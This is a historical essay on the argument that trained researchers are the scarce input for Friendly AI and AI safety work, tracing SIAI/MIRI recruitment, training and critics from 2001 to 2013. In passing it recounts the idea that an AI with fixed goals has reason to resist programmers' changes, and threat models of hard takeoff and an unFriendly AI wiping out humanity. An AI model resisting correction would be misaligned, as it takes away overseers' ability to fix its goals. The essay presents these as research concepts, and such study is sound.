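# Finding and training researchers for Friendly AI: the history of the claim that people are the bottleneck

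## What Friendly AI is, and what it means to call researchers the bottleneck

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence whose goals are good for humanity and stay good as it improves itself beyond human ability. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the idea at length in 2001. Since the early 2000s, people who worry about advanced AI have argued, in changing terms, that what AI safety lacks most is researchers able to do the work, and that someone has to find and train them years ahead. In 2026, entire fellowship programmes are based on that argument. Judging it requires knowing what work the researchers were needed for and what it means to call them the scarcest resource.

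### Friendly AI and the Singularity Institute

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) applies the term "Friendly AI" to AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Such a system is Friendly if its actions benefit people and do not harm them. This means it does what you ask as long as that hurts nobody else, and it causes no involuntary pain or death. The term does not imply any particular mechanism, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. The glossary also distinguishes an AI designed to be Friendly from one that actually is, and most of the difficulty is in making the design succeed.

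The system he had in mind was a "seed AI", built to rewrite its own code. He thought a single such system would most likely improve itself to far above human level in a "hard takeoff" lasting days or hours. Whether a takeoff can begin depends on how much computing power the system has and how well it rewrites itself. Neither depends on how good its goals are, so a takeoff could begin when a project's work on goals was only half done. He thought an unFriendly system that reached takeoff would be a total loss for humanity, so his rule was that the goals must be right before the system passes human level. He also planned for the worst case, as a bridge-builder allows for heavier traffic than he expects, so the first version could contain no unrecoverable error.

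Yudkowsky divides the problem into content (getting a particular decision right), acquisition (building an AI that can learn what is Friendly) and structure (building one that wants to learn it). He regards only structure as unique to Friendly AI, since any intelligent system has to acquire and correct beliefs. He also proposes that the AI treat its present goals as guesses about what is Friendly, and its programmers' statements as evidence. Such an AI has a reason to accept a programmer's changes to its goals, whereas an AI with fixed goals has a reason to resist them, because the changes look bad when judged by the goals it already has.

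This work didn't require a large workforce. Yudkowsky expected even an all-out project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. He thought deep understanding was scarce and expected the scarcity to get worse, because more computing power makes AI easier to build by letting brute force substitute for insight, but doesn't make a theory of Friendliness easier to invent. He thought that with the computing power of 2001, building an AI took more genius than making it Friendly, so anyone who could do the first could probably do the second. As computing got cheaper, that would eventually stop being true.

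Yudkowsky was then the only expert on the subject available at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which published the paper. He had founded this non-profit with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins in 2000, according to the entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. The Institute's stated goal was to build a self-improving AI itself. It also hoped to employ a "Friendship Evangelist" to advise other AI projects once it had the funding and personnel. Meanwhile, Yudkowsky offered the advice himself, but he could not sign confidentiality agreements because he also expected to lead the Institute's own project. This is an early case of work held up by the lack of a second person, though the Institute also lacked the money to hire one, and the paper does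 not separate the two causes.

By 2012 the Institute's mission had changed from creating Friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. In January 2013 the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Singularity University, a separate organisation, had bought the Institute's Singularity Summit the month before, and the two agreed on the name change to avoid confusion (MIRI, 2013). The new name also suited a narrower programme, because the Institute had handed its rationality teaching to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and now planned to do only research.

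The word "Friendly" fell out of use soon afterwards. MIRI's drafts of its research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but used "aligned AI" by 20 November, according to a participant in the discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined?* who writes as one of MIRI's staff. The same participant recalls that the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested "alignment" to MIRI; another asked Russell, who said that he had not coined the name. AI alignment is now the usual term for the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. AI safety is broader, and includes alignment, testing, security and related policy work. It also includes methods for keeping humans in control of a system whatever its goals, which a commenter on the EA Forum post *Don't call it AI alignment* distinguishes from alignment. A person who works in "AI safety" in 2026 may do nothing that Yudkowsky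 in 2001 would have recognised as Friendly AI research, so growth in the number of people working in AI safety does not imply growth in the number of Friendly AI researchers.

### What a bottleneck is

A bottleneck is the input that would raise output most if increased slightly, while more of the other inputs would add little. One researcher and one dollar are not comparable amounts, so the increases need a common measure, such as a one per cent rise in each input or the same sum of money spent on each. The definition concerns only the effect of adding a little more, so computers are not the bottleneck if every researcher already has enough of them, even though they are indispensable to AI research.

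In the simplest model with this property, output equals the smallest of the amounts that the inputs separately allow:

output = min(a₁x₁, a₂x₂, …, aₙxₙ)

Here xᵢ is the quantity of input i, and aᵢ is the output that one unit of it allows when no other input is scarce. Economists call this a fixed-proportions, or Leontief, production function.

Suppose a field has 30 able candidates, 6 supervisors who can each take 3 of them, and money for 40 posts. (The numbers are invented.) The candidates allow 30 projects, the supervisors 18 and the money 40, so the field gets

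min(30, 6 × 3, 40) = 18 supervised projects.

Funding 20 more posts or finding 20 more candidates would not increase the number of projects, but a seventh supervisor would add three. The eighth, ninth and tenth would also add three each, bringing the total to 30 projects and occupying all 30 candidates. An eleventh supervisor would then add no projects until someone recruited more candidates. If recruitment succeeded, money would be the next limit, at 40 projects.

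Because this field has only six supervisors, twelve able candidates have no place and 22 funded posts stand empty. The candidates would say that jobs are scarce, and the funder would say that talent is scarce. Both would be accurately describing what they see. Supervisors are researchers too, so "we need more people" is true of supervisors but false of candidates. Complaints like these became common between 2024 and 2026.

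Inputs are less rigid in practice than in the model. A supervisor might take a fourth candidate, which would give 24 projects with a quarter less attention each. Whether that is a gain depends on how much the lost attention mattered. An organisation can also use money to gain supervisors, by hiring senior people from elsewhere or paying juniors long enough for them to become senior. In that case more money adds nothing this year, but a lack of it may be what limits the field in five years. A claim about a bottleneck should therefore specify a date as well as an output.

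There is a worse misfit with the Friendly AI of 2001. Eighteen projects are better than twelve if projects add up. Yudkowsky wanted one workable theory, and he treated the intelligence needed to invent it as a fixed height. On that picture, researchers who fall short of the height contribute little, however many they are. As a toy version, let each of *n* researchers have an independent chance *p* of finding the theory. The chance that at least one of them does is

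1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 30 researchers has a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 3 per cent. Having ten times as many researchers, or giving each of the 30 a one in a hundred chance, would raise it to about 26 per cent. The choice between more researchers and better ones depends on whether anyone knows how to find or train a person with ten times the chance of success.

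### Three different shortages

"There is a shortage of AI safety researchers" can mean that few people do this work, which a census would show, given a rule for who counts. But few people repair church organs either, and that does not mean the world needs more of them. To show that there are too few researchers, one has to say what a larger number would produce.

It can also mean that one more researcher would contribute more than he or she costs. One test is to ask an organisation's director what donation would make up for losing the latest hire. If the hire costs $100,000 a year and the director would turn down $500,000, the director at least believes the claim. That is weak evidence, since directors have reasons to think well of the people they chose. Better evidence would come from comparing the research of similar teams after one of them gained or lost somebody. Both methods have to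 estimate the value of the next person rather than the average one. In the example above, a thirty-first candidate would add nothing even if all 18 projects were excellent.

The complaint may instead be that organisations have funded posts they cannot fill. The evidence for this is the number of funded posts, how long they stay open, how many applicants meet the standard, and what happens when the employer offers more pay. Pay matters because an employer who offers less than the market rate will have vacancies in any field, and those vacancies reflect a decision about salaries rather than a shortage of talent. Posts can also stay empty because nobody is free to supervise a new hire, as with the 22 in the example.

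Each of these claims can hold without the others. A field of ten people, all employed, may have no vacancies and no project for an eleventh, while a field of thousands may have hundreds of vacancies. The most confusing case is an organisation that values its next researcher at five times the salary but has no vacancy because it can't afford to open a post. In the terms of the later debate, it is funding-constrained (held back mainly by a lack of money) rather than talent-constrained (held back mainly by a lack of suitable people), even though a survey of how much it values its staff would make it look talent-constrained.

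### What the history has to answer

In October 2013 the claim was close to being MIRI's official plan. *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), a transcript on the site of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, records a discussion between MIRI and three outsiders. In it, Yudkowsky describes the strategy as bringing together people who can map the theoretical problems on the way to Friendly AI, and finding enough money to fund them. He names the people first, but he asks for both and offers no evidence about which was scarcer.

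The participants disagreed about who the work needs. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wanted "literally the smartest people in the world" working on the technical problems. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, thought this was oversimplified because people have different relevant skills, and he was not sure that mathematicians had the best set. Holden Karnofsky, who had called the meeting, asked whether MIRI was engaging the right community. If Steinhardt was right, a field could select heavily for mathematical brilliance and still lack the people it needed.

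Funders should spend on searching for such people if the ability is rare and more or less fixed, and on curricula and supervision if teaching can produce it. It is hard to tell which is true from a programme's results alone, because a programme that admits only the most able applicants will have impressive graduates even if it teaches them nothing. A better measure is the programme's counterfactual impact, the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without it. The nearest practical substitute is to compare participants with similar applicants whom the programme turned away.

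Yudkowsky and Steinhardt differed on how much these researchers could make AI safer if they worked outside the project building it. In the transcript from Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky says he never had much hope of taking a bundle of results to some arbitrary AI project thirty years later and making its system safe. He thought the builders would have to work with safety in mind from the start, so a researcher's value depends heavily on whether a project that cares about safety will use the work. Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety research people do beforehand, the later in development a project can add the results. On his view, research by outsiders is worth more than Yudkowsky allowed. Neither view covers researchers who train in AI safety and then take jobs in capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful whether or not it makes them safer.

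## 2001 to 2009: why Friendly AI researchers had to be trained before they were needed

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that anyone able to build an AI on the computers of the day could probably also make it Friendly. Five years later he wrote that no large pool of researchers was prepared to work on Friendliness, and that a person would need about ten years to prepare. Researchers therefore had to start training long before the need for them became urgent.

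He made this case in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", which he drafted in 2006 for a collection of essays on threats to humanity. Bostrom and Cirkovic printed a shortened version in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The draft's passage on training is missing from the corresponding section of the printed chapter, although the printed references still include the book he had cited for the ten-year figure. A Korean translation of the draft on MIRI's website, *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향*, includes the passage.

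### The argument for starting early

Yudkowsky begins with the possibility that an AI's intelligence will jump suddenly. In the version that Bostrom and Cirkovic printed, he compares self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The team added layers of uranium and graphite to slowly increase *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. The reaction kept dying down until *k* passed 1, when it could sustain itself.

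Suppose that each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to *k* more. If *k* is below 1, a single improvement leads to this many in total, counting itself:

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

In Yudkowsky's example, a value of 0.9994 gives a total of about 1,700 improvements before the process stops, while at 1.0006 the total has no limit. People who watched only the researchers' steady progress could easily miss how close the system was to the threshold. Yudkowsky said he could not calculate the chance of such a jump, but he thought it more likely than not. He still wanted the design to allow for the worst case, as he had in 2001.

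If the jump may come without warning, the theory has to be ready beforehand. Yudkowsky says in the draft that Friendliness is not a module that someone can invent when it is first needed and add to a finished design. He also thought the AI techniques of the time were unsuited to Friendliness, because nobody could see how a neural network reached its decisions, and evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by trial and selection, did not reliably preserve the goal its users had set. So an expert in either technique still had to learn most of what the work required.

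Yudkowsky believed that existing science contained enough knowledge to make a start, but that knowledge was spread across decision theory, probability theory, information theory, evolutionary biology, evolutionary psychology, cognitive psychology and AI, and no curriculum combined them. To estimate how long a person would need, he used the "ten-year rule" that nobody achieves outstanding performance in any field without at least ten years of effort. He added that his own experience of learning made him more worried.

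The timing can be written as an inequality. Let *W* be the years of warning before the theory is needed, *L* the years a researcher spends learning, and *R* the years of research after that. If nobody starts until the warning comes, the theory is late whenever

L + R > W.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning the subject takes ten years, the research takes another five, and the warning comes three years before the results are needed. If training starts only at the warning, the results arrive twelve years late. If learning takes only two years, they are still four years late, so the argument for starting early holds even if the ten-year rule is badly wrong. The rule matters more for deciding whom to rely on. If a good mathematician could learn the subject in two years, a funder could keep a small research effort going and hire experienced people when the need became clear. If it takes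 ten, somebody has to train specialists in advance.

Training researchers early means choosing their subjects before knowing what kind of AI will arrive, a drawback Yudkowsky did not discuss in this passage. The most capable systems of 2026 are neural networks. A student who had followed his list in 2006 would have learned probability and information theory, which help in understanding neural networks, and a good deal of evolutionary psychology, which helps much less.

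He considered the objection that it was too early to work on Friendly AI, and that anyone who tried would fail or produce "anti-science". He took it seriously, but asked how long the objectors had studied before concluding that too little was known. If they were right, he said, the task was to end that ignorance as fast as possible, since the risk would remain whether or not people were ready for it. This is a good reason to study the problem, but it does not show that the seven disciplines contained enough to solve it. He offered only his own impression that they did.

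### What a hundred million dollars could not buy

Yudkowsky doubted that money could produce suitable researchers quickly, which was a reason to train them years ahead. He predicted that if the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation set aside a hundred million dollars to study Friendly AI, a thousand scientists would at once rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant. He thought they would not be genuinely interested, because they had shown no curiosity before someone offered to pay them. While the subject was obscure, anyone who talked about it was presumably sincere, and a large grant would destroy that filter. Giving a field more money than it was prepared to use would probably produce "a mess of false solutions".

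Yudkowsky still wanted the field to have more money. He proposed multi-year grants for brilliant young scientists who had no track record and had become interested on their own, and he said this would take considerably more funding than existed. But he objected to a Manhattan Project at that early stage. In terms of the bottleneck model, he thought the field could use somewhat more money but would run out of suitable people long before it had spent a hundred million dollars.

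Elsewhere in the chapter, he uses the same sum as an example of something a determined group could get. He writes that raising a hundred million dollars is not easy, but it is vastly easier than pushing through a global political change. So he did not regard even a very large budget as out of reach, but he doubted that there was anyone to spend it on.

His evidence about the thousand scientists is weak, though, for reasons found elsewhere in his own text. He reports that AI researchers had no notion that anything was missing from their field, and people cannot be curious about a problem they have never heard of. The draft also describes a taboo in AI research on talking about human-level abilities, which developed after decades of large promises and public failures. A researcher who was privately interested had reason to keep quiet, and a grant from a respectable foundation would have made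 it safer to speak. Some of the thousand might have been the people he was looking for, but they would have been hard to pick out because hardly anyone was qualified to judge the proposals.

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used data from the US National Institutes of Health to study how scientists respond to money for particular topics. He found that it takes a great deal of money to move scientists even slightly away from their current subjects. That fits Yudkowsky's view that scientists can relabel a project much more easily than they can change it. But Myers also found signs that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky feared. Medical research has many experts who can review proposals, so the result may not carry over to a field with almost none.

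The closest thing to a real test came in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, invited proposals for research on reducing the risks of AI. Elon Musk was funding the programme with $10 million, and the institute planned to award about $6 million of it in this round. Open Philanthropy worked closely with the institute on the proposals, judged that there were more good ones than the available money could fund, and added $1,186,000. According to the institute's announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, 37 teams were to share about $7 million, an average of roughly $190,000 each.

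On that occasion there were more good proposals than the money could fund. This counts against the idea that any sizeable grant programme must mostly fund noise, but it is a weak test of Yudkowsky's claim about 2006. The sum was only about 7 per cent of the one he discussed. Nine years had passed, and Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI. The call also covered much more than Friendly AI, and the reviewers were judging plans, which can look good and still produce nothing useful.

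### How good is the ten-year rule?

Yudkowsky cited the psychologist John R. Hayes, whose book *The Complete Problem Solver* came out in 1981. Hayes had looked at 76 well-known composers and asked how far into their careers they wrote the works that people still record. Of some 500 works, only three dated from before the composer's tenth year, and those three came from the eighth or ninth. Yudkowsky's example was Mozart, who he said began composing symphonies at four and took another 13 years to compose outstanding ones. (Mozart's first known symphony actually dates from when he was eight, which would make the interval about nine years.)

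Hayes studied only composers who had succeeded, so his figures show that hardly anyone becomes great in less than a decade, but not how many people worked for a decade without success. Many of the composers also began as children, Mozart at four, so they spent some of their ten years growing up. A mathematician who turns to Friendly AI at 25 has already done that. Composers are also judged against other composers, in an old and crowded art. In 2006 almost nobody was working on Friendly AI, so a newcomer could quickly become one of the leading researchers and might still be far from a solution.

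Anders Ericsson and colleagues argued in 1993 for the importance of "deliberate practice", meaning effortful exercises designed to correct particular weaknesses. They reported that the best violin students at a Berlin academy had practised more than the less accomplished ones. In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled 88 studies and found that differences in practice accounted for roughly a quarter of the differences in performance in games such as chess, about a fifth in music and in sport, about 5 per cent in education, and about 1 per cent or less in professions. These shares correspond to correlations of about 0.5 for games and about 0.1 or less for professions.

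Research is closer to a profession than to chess, so the lowest figure seems to count against the ten-year rule. It does not show that training is useless.

If everyone in a study has trained for many years, practice cannot explain much of the difference between them, even if all of them needed it. Performance in a profession is also harder to score than a chess game, and poor measurement alone makes practice appear to explain less. Ericsson also objected that many of the pooled studies had counted activities that were not deliberate practice. The results do show that people with similar amounts of practice differ a great deal, so a programme that wants outstanding researchers has to choose them well and give them time to train. Yudkowsky assumed this when he asked for young scientists who were already brilliant.

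*The pivot penalty in research* (2025), by Ryan Hill and colleagues, provides better evidence on whether established scientists can change field quickly. It analyzes millions of papers and patents and finds that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. This was true even when an outside event, such as COVID-19, drew them to a new subject. The finding supports Yudkowsky's doubt that a field can call in experts from elsewhere when it needs them.

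The penalty is an average, however, and a problem that one good theory would solve may depend on the researchers who are exceptions to it. Francis Crick trained as a physicist, turned to biology in 1947, and published the structure of DNA with James Watson six years later. Chemists in Germany discovered the fission of uranium at the end of 1938, and Fermi's reactor was running four years later, because the physicists who built it already knew most of the physics. Yudkowsky held that Friendly AI had no such neighbouring field to draw on. A critic could answer that a good logician or decision theorist would need perhaps two or three years to become ready for the work. In 2006 neither Yudkowsky nor the critic could have pointed to more than a handful of people who had tried to make the move.

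### The people Yudkowsky wanted, and the essays

Yudkowsky described the people he was looking for in *So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer*, a page on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence and its consequences. He separated tasks that a good programmer could do without understanding the AI's theory from tasks that required a deep grasp of it. He thought there might be a few places on the simpler tasks for people who were not geniuses, but he expected stiff competition for them. He was still looking for exceptional people in 2012, when he set out criteria for team members.

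In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls that in late 2002 he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that they would have been fatal, to the extent that they were coherent at all. He decided that he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code. He writes that this was hard to say because AI researchers gave credit for code, or at least for a company about to write some, and had no category for a person still working out what he needed to know. He dates the start of his "training as a rationalist" to that moment.

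The episode helps to explain why someone who wanted AI researchers spent years writing about how to think. By his own account, he had failed to update his beliefs for six years, and not for lack of intelligence. The early profile of a Friendly AI researcher had put most weight on brilliance. But if very clever people can make that kind of mistake, and the first serious error with a powerful AI may be the last, then a researcher has to be good at noticing when they are wrong.

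From late 2006 Yudkowsky published hundreds of essays on the blog Overcoming Bias, and in 2009 they became the core of LessWrong, a community site for improving one's reasoning. They dealt with probability, evolution, human biases and AI, and covered much of the scattered knowledge he had listed in the draft. In 2011 he explained that he had spent several years trying and failing to get other people involved, and wrote the essays after realising that he first had to teach the basics people needed to follow the advanced arguments. Since then, he said, the Singularity Institute had been growing faster and attracting more interesting people.

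This is good evidence that recruitment was one of his purposes, but the recruits he described were not only researchers. His examples of the basics included the tendency to care roughly as much about a few victims as about many, which matters at least as much to a donor choosing a cause as to a person designing an AI. In a 2009 LessWrong post, *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, he wrote openly that the site was meant to help causes whose merits take more than the usual amount of rationality to see. The site also asked users to avoid the subject of AI for its first weeks, which would be odd if its only purpose were to recruit AI researchers. Readers at the time disagreed about the purpose. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, one reader guessed that the blog was Yudkowsky's project for enhancing human intelligence, and another replied that he had made a similar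 suggestion weeks before, which Yudkowsky had denied.

As for the essays' success, Yudkowsky gave no figures in 2011, and nobody can say how fast the Institute would have grown without them.

Another reader, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected to the training itself. He wrote in the same comments that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected a solution to take longer than building the first powerful AI, which would make Yudkowsky too late. A second commenter replied that there is no point in finishing first unless the result is good. That addresses Legg's point about timing, but not his point about needing a concrete design. If people learn what matters about AI safety by working on actual AI systems, years of preparatory reading are a poor substitute, and the best-trained safety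 researchers may come from the projects that build AI.

### Hibbard's objection: the owners decide

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the Institute was concentrating on the wrong people. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) called the Institute's neglect of politics a fundamental error. He quoted *Creating Friendly AI*, in which Yudkowsky expected any regulations that Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable" and argued that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to be able to handle Friendliness.

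Hibbard replied that corporations and governments, not researchers, would choose the values of the largest AIs, because they would own them. He expected corporations to choose profit and governments to choose political and military power. He thought the breakthroughs might well come from individuals who wanted to serve everyone, but those individuals would publish their ideas, sell them or produce them for hire. A government could also seize the ideas, as he said had happened with encryption research in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on computers costing five billion dollars, which no individual researcher could afford. He therefore wanted a public movement strong enough to bring about regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development, much as governments regulate pollution and dangerous products.

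On this view, training more Friendly AI researchers achieves little, because the owner of an AI can ignore their theory. But a regulator also needs to know what to require, and writing definitions that an inspector could enforce is research. Hibbard himself complained that the Institute's guidelines did not rigorously define terms such as "good" and "programmers' intentions", so a wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself. The Institute asked him to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did.

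In the chapter that Bostrom and Cirkovic published, Yudkowsky explained why he put politics second. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. He called strategies that need everyone unworkable. Those that need a majority, such as laws, take decades and a large movement. A local strategy needs only "a concentration of will, talent, and funding" sufficient for a specific task. He argued that a law most people obey is enough if a single dangerous AI can do only limited damage. But if the first AI to pass some threshold can wipe out humanity, one project that breaks the law is enough for a catastrophe, and safety depends on someone getting Friendly AI right before that happens. He also thought AI would be much harder to police than nuclear weapons, because computers are far more widespread than enriched uranium. He would not have opposed limits on supercomputers, since he did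 not expect a Friendly AI project to need one.

So the two men disagreed largely about facts. Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, suggested during the 2003 discussion that a key difference was how quickly they expected the change to come. If AI improves slowly on enormous machines, its owners are few and visible and a government has time to act, but regulation is likely to miss a sudden jump that a small group sets off on ordinary computers. Hibbard's forecast about hardware has held up better, since companies now train the most capable systems in data centres that cost billions of dollars.

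Yudkowsky's 2006 argument also undercut one of his own reasons for doing without regulation. In 2001 he had relied on the brightest AI researchers to deal with Friendliness. By 2006 he reported that AI researchers did not see it as part of their problem, in which case their brilliance was no protection. The remedy could be to train specialists or to force projects to pay attention through regulation, and the Institute kept to training. The encyclopedia entry *Friendly artificial intelligence* cites a later writer, McGinnis, who preferred peer review to regulation for technical questions and described MIRI as generally aiming to avoid government involvement. Hibbard attributed this attitude to contempt for the general public, and compared the Institute's supporters to the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. By 2022 Yudkowsky doubted that more researchers would be enough.

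## 2009 to 2013: the plan to assemble a Friendly AI team

By 2009 Yudkowsky's essays had attracted a readership, and the Singularity Institute (SIAI) began looking there for people who could help it. *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* (2009) explained that the Institute was still finding out who was available and what they might do. By mid-2012 the Institute had run a residential programme, was setting up a summer camp and a separate training organisation, and had published a description of the team it hoped to build.

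### The Visiting Fellows

The Visiting Fellows programme began in June 2009. Fifteen LessWrong readers spent that summer in a big house in Santa Clara, California, and by December the Institute was taking applicants year-round. Anna Salamon, who handled the applications, wrote in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009) that the Institute would cover room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but would not pay a stipend. Stays lasted from a week to three months, according to *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010).

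Salamon wanted people who got things done, aspired to rationality and cared about reducing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). "Dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy" was a bonus, listed alongside management experience, legal training and web design. She knew of more than one brilliant person who had not made contact because they feared they were not good enough. Some readers said Yudkowsky's page on seed AI programmers had put them off. He replied that the page described the final programming team, and that the Institute had work for other people too.

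Some fellows worked on decision theory, while others improved the LessWrong wiki or wrote papers on the risks of AI. A software developer from Sweden spent five weeks there during a vacation, working on papers and on the website of the Singularity Summit, the Institute's conference. The developer later returned and looked for a programming job nearby, partly to earn money to donate. A summer intern also came back, as a volunteer, and worked mostly on writing, such as academic papers.

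Karnofsky (2011) interviewed the Institute that February for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he had co-founded. According to his notes, the fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month, roughly a third of the Institute's spending of about $500,000 a year. At least some of the people in the house now received $1,500 a month as well as room and board. The Institute said donations had almost covered the cost. Fellows were trying at the time to formalise updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation. The programme ended in that form in March 2011, and the Institute planned a "Rationality Bootcamp" for the summer.

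Insiders later disagreed about the programme's purpose. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), one recalled that it was mostly meant to sort people into useful roles, including replacing the existing managers. Another had never heard of that purpose and suspected that the first had inferred it afterwards from "what ended up happening". The second person remembered an internal scoring system that gave fellows points for conference papers and for votes on their LessWrong posts, but none for improving the organisation. So the Institute may have found managers through a programme that rewarded writing. It is unclear how many researchers the programme produced, and nobody seems to have compared the fellows with the applicants the Institute turned away.

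By the Institute's own account, a lack of money was not holding up the Friendly AI team at this point. It told Karnofsky that it had no immediate plans for more funding, though a project with the right people and groundwork could cost several million dollars a year. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor, agreed that the Institute seemed to have enough money for what it was doing, according to Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a record of their phone call and emails.

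### Six criteria and "very close to 0"

Luke Muehlhauser came to the Institute as an intern, joined the staff in September 2011 and soon became executive director. In June 2012 he published *Building toward a Friendly AI team* on LessWrong. He did not regard it as obvious that the Institute should host such a team. But he thought that preparing for one would be worthwhile anyway, because it would make the Institute more effective and bring able people to the cause. He called these people "superhero mathematicians" and gave six main criteria:

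- **Mathematical ability**, probably at the level of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The team would have to invent a lot of new mathematics.
- **Trustworthiness.** Muehlhauser expected most of the work to concern the design of AI systems in general, which could be dangerous in the hands of people who cared less about safety.
- **Altruism**, because the fate of humanity might be in the team's hands.
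- **Determination**, because the problem was very hard.
- **Deep commitment to reducing AI risk.** A hedge fund or Google might otherwise hire someone away, along with everything that person knew.
- **Unusual rationality**, to avoid philosophical confusion and to help the group work together.

Muehlhauser warned that the number of people on Earth who qualified might be "very close to 0", especially because of the commitment criterion. The Institute would therefore have to create some. He thought mathematical ability was harder to change than the other traits, so his rough procedure started with it:

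1. Find people with the required mathematical ability.
2. Train them in AI risk and rationality.
3. Concentrate on the few who become deeply committed to both.
4. Select the most altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working and determined of those.
5. Try them out for three months and keep the best few.

The arithmetic shows why he expected so few. Suppose that 10,000 people have the mathematical ability, 5 per cent of them become committed after training, 10 per cent of those have the right character, and 20 per cent of the remainder do well in the trial. (Muehlhauser gave no pass rates, so these are invented.) The number left is

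10,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 10.

Each later rate has to be the rate among people who passed the earlier stages. Multiplying three rates measured in the original 10,000 would assume that the traits are unrelated. If committed people are more likely than others to have the right character, so that 30 per cent of them pass the second stage, the result is 30 people. If intense commitment tends to go with poor judgement and only 4 per cent pass, the result is 4. Without knowing how the traits overlap, one can say only that the answer lies between 0 and 500, where 500 would require everyone who passed the strictest test to pass the other two.

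Dropping a criterion makes an even larger difference. With unrelated traits, the Institute would have 50 people if it dropped the trial, 100 if it dropped the character test, or 200 if it dropped the commitment test. Muehlhauser had named commitment as the main reason hardly anyone qualified, so much of the shortage depended on whether the team needed it.

The pool of 10,000 was also generous. One commenter put the number of olympiad medallists at under 500 a year, and at the same pass rates, 500 a year would supply one team member every two years. If it cost $1,000 to find and train each of the 10,000, the Institute would spend $10 million to get ten people, before paying for any trials. Muehlhauser pointed out that every step of his procedure cost money, so a shortage of people can be partly a shortage of money to search for them.

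### Where the Institute looked

Muehlhauser described the recruiting channels the same month in *Reaching young math/compsci talent*. He preferred young people because he thought they were more open to radical ideas, less tied to a career and better at inventing mathematics. He called *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* one of his best tools. Yudkowsky had been publishing the novel, in which Harry applies scientific reasoning to magic, online in instalments since 2010. Muehlhauser said a surprisingly large proportion of people in mathematics and computer science departments read it, but gave no figure. He considered printing the first chapters cheaply in Taiwan and distributing them to leading departments.

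SPARC was a free summer programme on rationality for high-school students with exceptional mathematical ability. It ran for about a week in August 2012, and Muehlhauser expected it to cost roughly $30,000. The organisers chose students largely by contest results and mailed invitations to many of those they wanted. They planned no classes on existential risk, but Muehlhauser expected the camp to interest students in effective ways of doing good more generally. Someone defending the camp in the comments mentioned that it put students in contact with the Institute. A critic asked whether it would do better than letting established mathematics camps teach these students and approaching them a few years later. A defender replied that those camps taught different things, and asked what measure of effectiveness the critic had in mind. The critic had no good measure to suggest, and the Institute's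 side offered none.

With more money, Muehlhauser would also have sponsored programming contests and the olympiad itself, and arranged conversations between promising students and mathematically able people who already worked on AI risk.

In 2012, Salamon founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) with Julia Galef, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch. CFAR took over the Institute's rationality teaching, and Muehlhauser hoped it would work out how to make people more rational than anyone yet was, starting with the Institute's own staff. If it succeeded, more candidates would meet the sixth criterion. CFAR could also do things the Institute thought unwise to do itself, such as developing products to sell.

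Some readers objected to the emphasis on youth. One asked whether the Institute would turn away the physicist Edward Witten, then 60, and Muehlhauser said it would not. Another quoted a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who found that mathematicians' output peaks around the late twenties or early thirties and later falls to less than a quarter of the peak. The average quality of each contribution, however, hardly changes with age. The same reader then recalled once citing studies that found middle-aged scientists to be the most productive, and was no longer sure which studies were right.

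### Do olympiad medals predict research?

A commenter on *Building toward a Friendly AI team* who had won a medal in another science olympiad asked, "What is with you guys and the math olympiad?" The commenter wrote that many able people never enter such contests, and that those who win may have had good teachers or enthusiastic parents. Another reader added that contestants train for years on problems designed to be solvable, which is different from research. Commenting on the fellows programme in 2010, a reader who had taught high-school students had said that students who were good at contests and little else often tackled only problems they were confident they could solve.

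The Institute's defenders accepted that research achievements would be a better guide, but hardly any 17-year-olds have them. Even when school students have done research, an adviser may have chosen the problem and planned the steps. Contests are standardised and widely available. A medallist who had helped to select students for SPARC argued that contests produced far fewer false positives than almost any other sign available before a research career begins. The medallist added that most people at the "medal-winning level" have no medal and some medallists are below it, so the phrase loosely described great ability.

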